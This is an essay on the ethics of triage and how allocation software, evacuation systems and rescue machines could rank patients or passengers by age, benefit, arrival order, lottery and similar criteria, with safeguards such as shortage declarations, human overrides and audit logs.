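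Clinicians want guidance but resist rules that bind them. The Deutscher Behindertenrat writes that 14 doctors and the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, challenged the German triage law in court because the doctors considered it an unacceptable limit on their professional freedom. When they won, the Ärztekammer Bremen, a regional doctors' body, welcomed the decision in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). Yet the British Medical Association had asked the government to publish guidance in 2020. Doctors can reasonably want a rule that spares them from deciding alone and still object to one that stops them acting on what they see. Software that suggests which patients to treat first, and lets a doctor depart from the suggestion with a recorded reason, would meet both wishes better than software that gives binding instructions.

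### Women, children and the young

"Women and children first" is practical because an officer on a dark deck can apply it at a glance. One could also defend it as compensation for a physical disadvantage, since women in the shipwreck records survived less often than men. But sex is a poor guide to who needs help, and the rule would put an athletic woman ahead of an old man who can't climb a ladder.

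A crew in a hurry may not be able to assess each passenger, but a ship's computer could do much of this beforehand, using a list of who sleeps on the lowest deck and who has asked for help with stairs. It should send help to those people first, regardless of sex. It should consider pregnancy, however, because pregnancy can change a patient's medical risk and a second life may depend on the treatment.

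Any boarding rule also needs to prevent a boat from leaving with an empty place while someone who could use it is waiting. A machine that counted seats and people on each deck could have directed men to some of the 500 places that went unused on the *Titanic*. Waiting to fill a boat delays its departure, though, so the system would need a latest departure time for each one.

Children have a claim to be helped first because they need more help, regardless of how many years they have left. A four-year-old can't open a heavy door or follow a sign. An evacuation system should treat a child and the adult in charge as one group that needs two places. Splitting them up would save a place in one boat, but the adult might then delay everyone else by searching for the child.

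Ethicists disagree about whether a 30-year-old should go before a 70-year-old. Persad and colleagues think so, because the younger person has had less life and everyone who is old was once young. Opponents hold that each person's remaining life matters equally to that person, and that ranking by age implies that old people count for less.

A ranking can also use age as evidence about survival without taking a side in this dispute. If a 70-year-old has a 60% chance of surviving and a 30-year-old has a 20% chance, a rule that uses age only as evidence ranks the older patient first, while "youngest first" ranks the younger patient first.

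A hospital system should therefore use age only where tests show it improves the prediction of survival. It should have no age cut-offs and should include the examination that American law requires. Where the law allows, it could favour a child over an adult when their chances are about equal, as New York does. A legislature should decide whether to go further. Ignoring age would lead to more deaths in some populations. In the Rochester simulation, ranking by age saved about 12 more patients per 1,000 than ranking by exact SOFA score.

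### People who help others

The rule at sea is that the crew leave last, while some hospital protocols give staff priority for treatment. The maritime rule exists because the crew control the boats and could easily save themselves first. It needs an exception, like Justice Baldwin's, for anyone needed to handle the boats or treat the injured.

A rescue machine can follow "helpers last" more strictly than a person can. Its own survival should matter only for the lives it could still save. A drone with a failing battery should stay above a casualty until medics arrive, unless recharging would let it find more people. The rule should also apply to the machine's owners, so that dispatch software never moves a paying subscriber or a manager's relative up the queue. The owners would lose equipment and perhaps income, but no lives would be lost.

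The main argument for putting health workers first is that they can save others. The expected number of extra lives saved is the chance that the worker recovers in time multiplied by the number of people the worker would then save. A nurse on a ventilator has a close to zero chance of returning to work during the same surge. A paramedic with a cut arm at a bomb site may have a high chance, because she could be treating others ten minutes after someone bandages her.

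Accepting a risk for others is a fair reason to favour the nurse, but it is equally strong for a hospital cleaner who caught the same infection, and health workers often write the protocols that reward them. A system should therefore give helpers priority for vaccines, masks and quick treatments that keep them working, based on their actual exposure. Stanford's formula shows why someone should check the resulting list for missing groups. The system should not consider helpers' jobs when allocating ventilators.

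### Survival or benefit

Ranking by predicted survival has wide public support, and it was the only criterion Germany's 2022 law allowed. It saves the most lives if everyone who misses out will die. Often, though, some patients would survive without an intensive care bed or ambulance, so it is better to rank patients by how much the treatment improves their chances of survival.

Suppose one intensive care bed is free. A woman with severe asthma has a 95% chance of surviving in intensive care and 85% on an ordinary ward. A man with septic shock has a 50% chance in intensive care and 10% on the ward. Ranking patients by their chance of surviving in intensive care would give her the bed, raising her chances by 10 percentage points. Ranking them by how much the bed improves their chances would give it to him, raising his by 40. Over 100 such choices, ranking by benefit would save about 30 more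 people.

But past refusals can bias the records from which a system learns to predict benefit. Hospitals should therefore rank by benefit only for decisions in which they have studied both treated and untreated patients, and otherwise let doctors judge.

Taking length of treatment into account can save more lives but disadvantage disabled people. A bed that is free for 20 days can treat one patient who needs all 20 or two who need ten each. If each patient has a 60% chance of surviving with the bed, the expected number of survivors is 0.6 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The British respondents strongly favoured shorter treatment, but a patient whose disability slows recovery would then almost always lose out. Utah dropped the criterion to prevent this, although the example shows that doing so can greatly reduce the number of survivors. A system should leave out length of treatment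 where the law requires, but officials should say openly that fewer patients may survive as a result.

The Deutscher Behindertenrat wants to go further and stop doctors from comparing survival chances among patients who have a real prospect of surviving. It argues that such comparisons are especially likely to lead to discrimination. A hospital might have ten ventilators and twenty patients who will die without one, ten with a 70% chance of surviving on a ventilator and ten with a 30% chance. Treating the patients with the better chances would save seven people on average, while a lottery would save five.

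That loss of two lives assumes perfect knowledge of each patient's chances. With a score as weak as SOFA, the loss is much smaller. In Rochester, ranking by the exact score saved about 17 more patients per 1,000 than a lottery did, or a third of a life for every 20 patients. The Deutscher Behindertenrat's proposal therefore loses few lives while predictions are poor, but will lose more as software improves. A reasonable compromise is to rank patients only when they differ by more than the system's measured error.

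### Excluding whole groups

A list of excluded conditions is quick to use and treats everyone with the same diagnosis alike. But it excludes people who would have survived with treatment, and these lists have often included groups that people already undervalue, such as Madrid's care-home residents.

The best argument for such exclusion lists is that they save time. That argument mostly fails for software, which can assess a patient individually as fast as it can look up a diagnosis. A system should therefore never set anyone's priority to zero because of a diagnosis, address or age. It may put a patient last after individual findings show that treatment has almost no chance of working, as with some of the burns in New York's guideline.

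Designers also have to look for unwritten exclusions. They can run the system on a year of past cases and list every group that never receives the resource. If nobody from one care home ever gets an ambulance within the target time, the rule excludes its residents, whatever its designers intended. This test takes computing time and some staff hours, all before an emergency begins.

### Taking treatment from one patient for another

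Supporters of reallocation argue that arriving first doesn't give a patient a stronger claim. If a hospital never takes a ventilator back, a patient with a 10% chance of survival can keep it while another with a 70% chance dies waiting for one. Many philosophers see no moral difference between not starting a treatment and stopping it when the reasons and results are the same.

Opponents reply that a patient on a ventilator depends on it, and that a doctor who removes it to treat someone else causes a death instead of failing to prevent one. Patients also need to trust that their doctors won't abandon them. The Deutscher Behindertenrat wants every German state to forbid hospitals to end treatment that still makes medical sense, and Britain's draft rule left reallocation out. Most members of the British public who answered a questionnaire said they would permit reallocation.

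Even if reallocation is morally acceptable, simple rules can make it wasteful. Suppose a patient has completed six days of a ten-day course on a ventilator and has a 50% chance of surviving. A newcomer has a 60% chance and needs the full ten days. A rule that compares only their chances would give the ventilator to the newcomer. But the first patient needs four more days, so keeping her on it yields 0.125 expected survivors per ventilator-day, compared with 0.06 for the newcomer. If patients keep arriving, letting her finish saves more lives. In simulations, New York's time trials did harm for a similar reason.

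No system should order a reallocation by itself. It can alert staff when a treatment seems to have stopped working, since doctors sometimes withdraw treatment for that reason in normal times too. If a legislature permits reallocation, the software should require a large difference in prospects and a minimum period that suits the disease, and it should never offer a patient's own ventilator to anyone else. Refusing all reallocation will cause some deaths, but the New York studies suggest that a badly timed rule can cause more.

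### Arrival order and lotteries

First come, first served needs no scores and lets doctors keep treating the patient in front of them. It works well when everyone will be served soon. In disasters, it favours people who were close to the resource or could walk to it, as many did after the Tokyo sarin attack.

Starting the clock when someone first asks for help would reduce that bias, although people without a phone would still be at a disadvantage. A machine can also use waiting time in a more limited way, by slowly raising a patient's priority as they wait. Someone with a broken wrist then won't wait in an emergency department indefinitely while sicker people keep arriving. The increase must stay small enough that no length of wait puts that patient ahead of someone in cardiac arrest.

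A lottery is fairer than arrival order when patients are otherwise about equal, because money and location can't influence it. Critics correctly object that it discards information. New York's three broad bands, which left most choices to chance, saved about three or four fewer patients per 1,000 in Rochester than the exact score did. That loss is small, and worth accepting to avoid treating a one-point difference as reliable. The British respondents seem to have agreed, since more of them chose the coin toss when the difference between patients was small.

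The system should make the draw with a proper random number generator, not by relying on a language model to give different answers on different runs. The model's answers may favour one kind of patient, and a member of staff could rerun it until it gave the answer they wanted. The system should draw once and record the result with the list of people who took part, which takes less than a second.

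### Procedures that should surround the ranking

A system should search for spare capacity before it ranks anyone. A hospital computer could check every bed within a two-hour journey, and an evacuation system could check other exits and lifts. The search takes seconds, but staff have to confirm that the bed exists and find a team to move the patient. Summers and Suntharalingam note that many, though not all, parts of the UK now have permanent, funded transfer services. Germany moved patients between states through its "cloverleaf" system during the pandemic, and the Deutscher Behindertenrat wants binding rules for such transfers. If someone will die within minutes without treatment, staff should skip the search and treat them.

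The system should also rank people only after someone has declared a shortage. In a hospital, the software could keep its rationing function locked until a named official declares one, and lock it again after 24 hours unless the official renews the declaration. This would make it harder for staff to start turning people away while beds are still free. But officials might declare a shortage too late. The Deutscher Behindertenrat would allow triage only after an express finding that the health system had collapsed, and by then paramedics might have been rationing care informally for weeks. Ambulance services therefore need their own trigger. At a bomb site, the first responder's report that casualties outnumber the crew should be enough, because people would die while the crew waited for an official.

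Machines that guide people should be truthful about the danger, since there is little evidence that honest warnings cause panic. A robot or loudspeaker should state the hazard, where it is, what to do and when the system last checked the route. If its sensors fail, it should report that conditions are unknown. A fuller message takes a few more seconds, and some people will use the extra information to choose a different exit, sometimes a worse one. But others may notice that the advice no longer matches what they see, which could stop one error from sending a whole crowd into smoke.

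If a hospital patient doesn't get an intensive care bed because none is free, staff should not tell the family that intensive care wouldn't have helped. The record should give scarcity as the reason, which also keeps the refusal from being labelled as a medical judgement in future training data.

Someone has to be accountable for each decision, and that person should know it beforehand. Germany's law, now void, gave this responsibility to two doctors. If each doctor took 15 minutes to examine a patient, 20 patients would take ten hours of doctors' time during a shortage. A hospital could seek a second doctor's opinion only when the software and the first doctor disagree, but it might then miss errors that they both make.

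If a person had to approve every tag at the scene of a disaster, the time saved by sorting a casualty in ten seconds would be lost. A named commander should instead be accountable for the rule and its settings, and any responder should be able to change a tag. A person who clicks "approve" on every screen adds delay without adding judgement, so the hospital should measure how often its staff overrule the system and whether they were right.

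Finally, the system should log the information it had, the version of the rule it applied, how it ranked people, who overruled it and why, and what happened to everyone, including those it turned away. Auditors could then compare its results with those of a lottery, test it on pairs of patients who differ only in sex or disability, and lengthen a time-limited trial of treatment that is too short for a new disease. Most of this recording is automatic. Following up refused patients takes more work, but nobody can tell whom the rule harmed without knowing their outcomes.

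While writing the 2024 Section 504 rules, HHS considered suggestions for appeals, second opinions and independent review boards that include disabled people. It called them potentially promising but declined to require them. Hospitals can still set them up, but an appeal during a shortage has to finish within hours to help the patient.

Doctors may also fear that an honest log will be used against them. Since Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned the triage law, doctors can no longer rely on its criteria when they allocate treatment, and Heuking warns of consequences for their criminal liability in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025). This gives doctors a reason to write as little as possible. Legislatures could change this by protecting staff who follow a published rule and record their reasons accurately.
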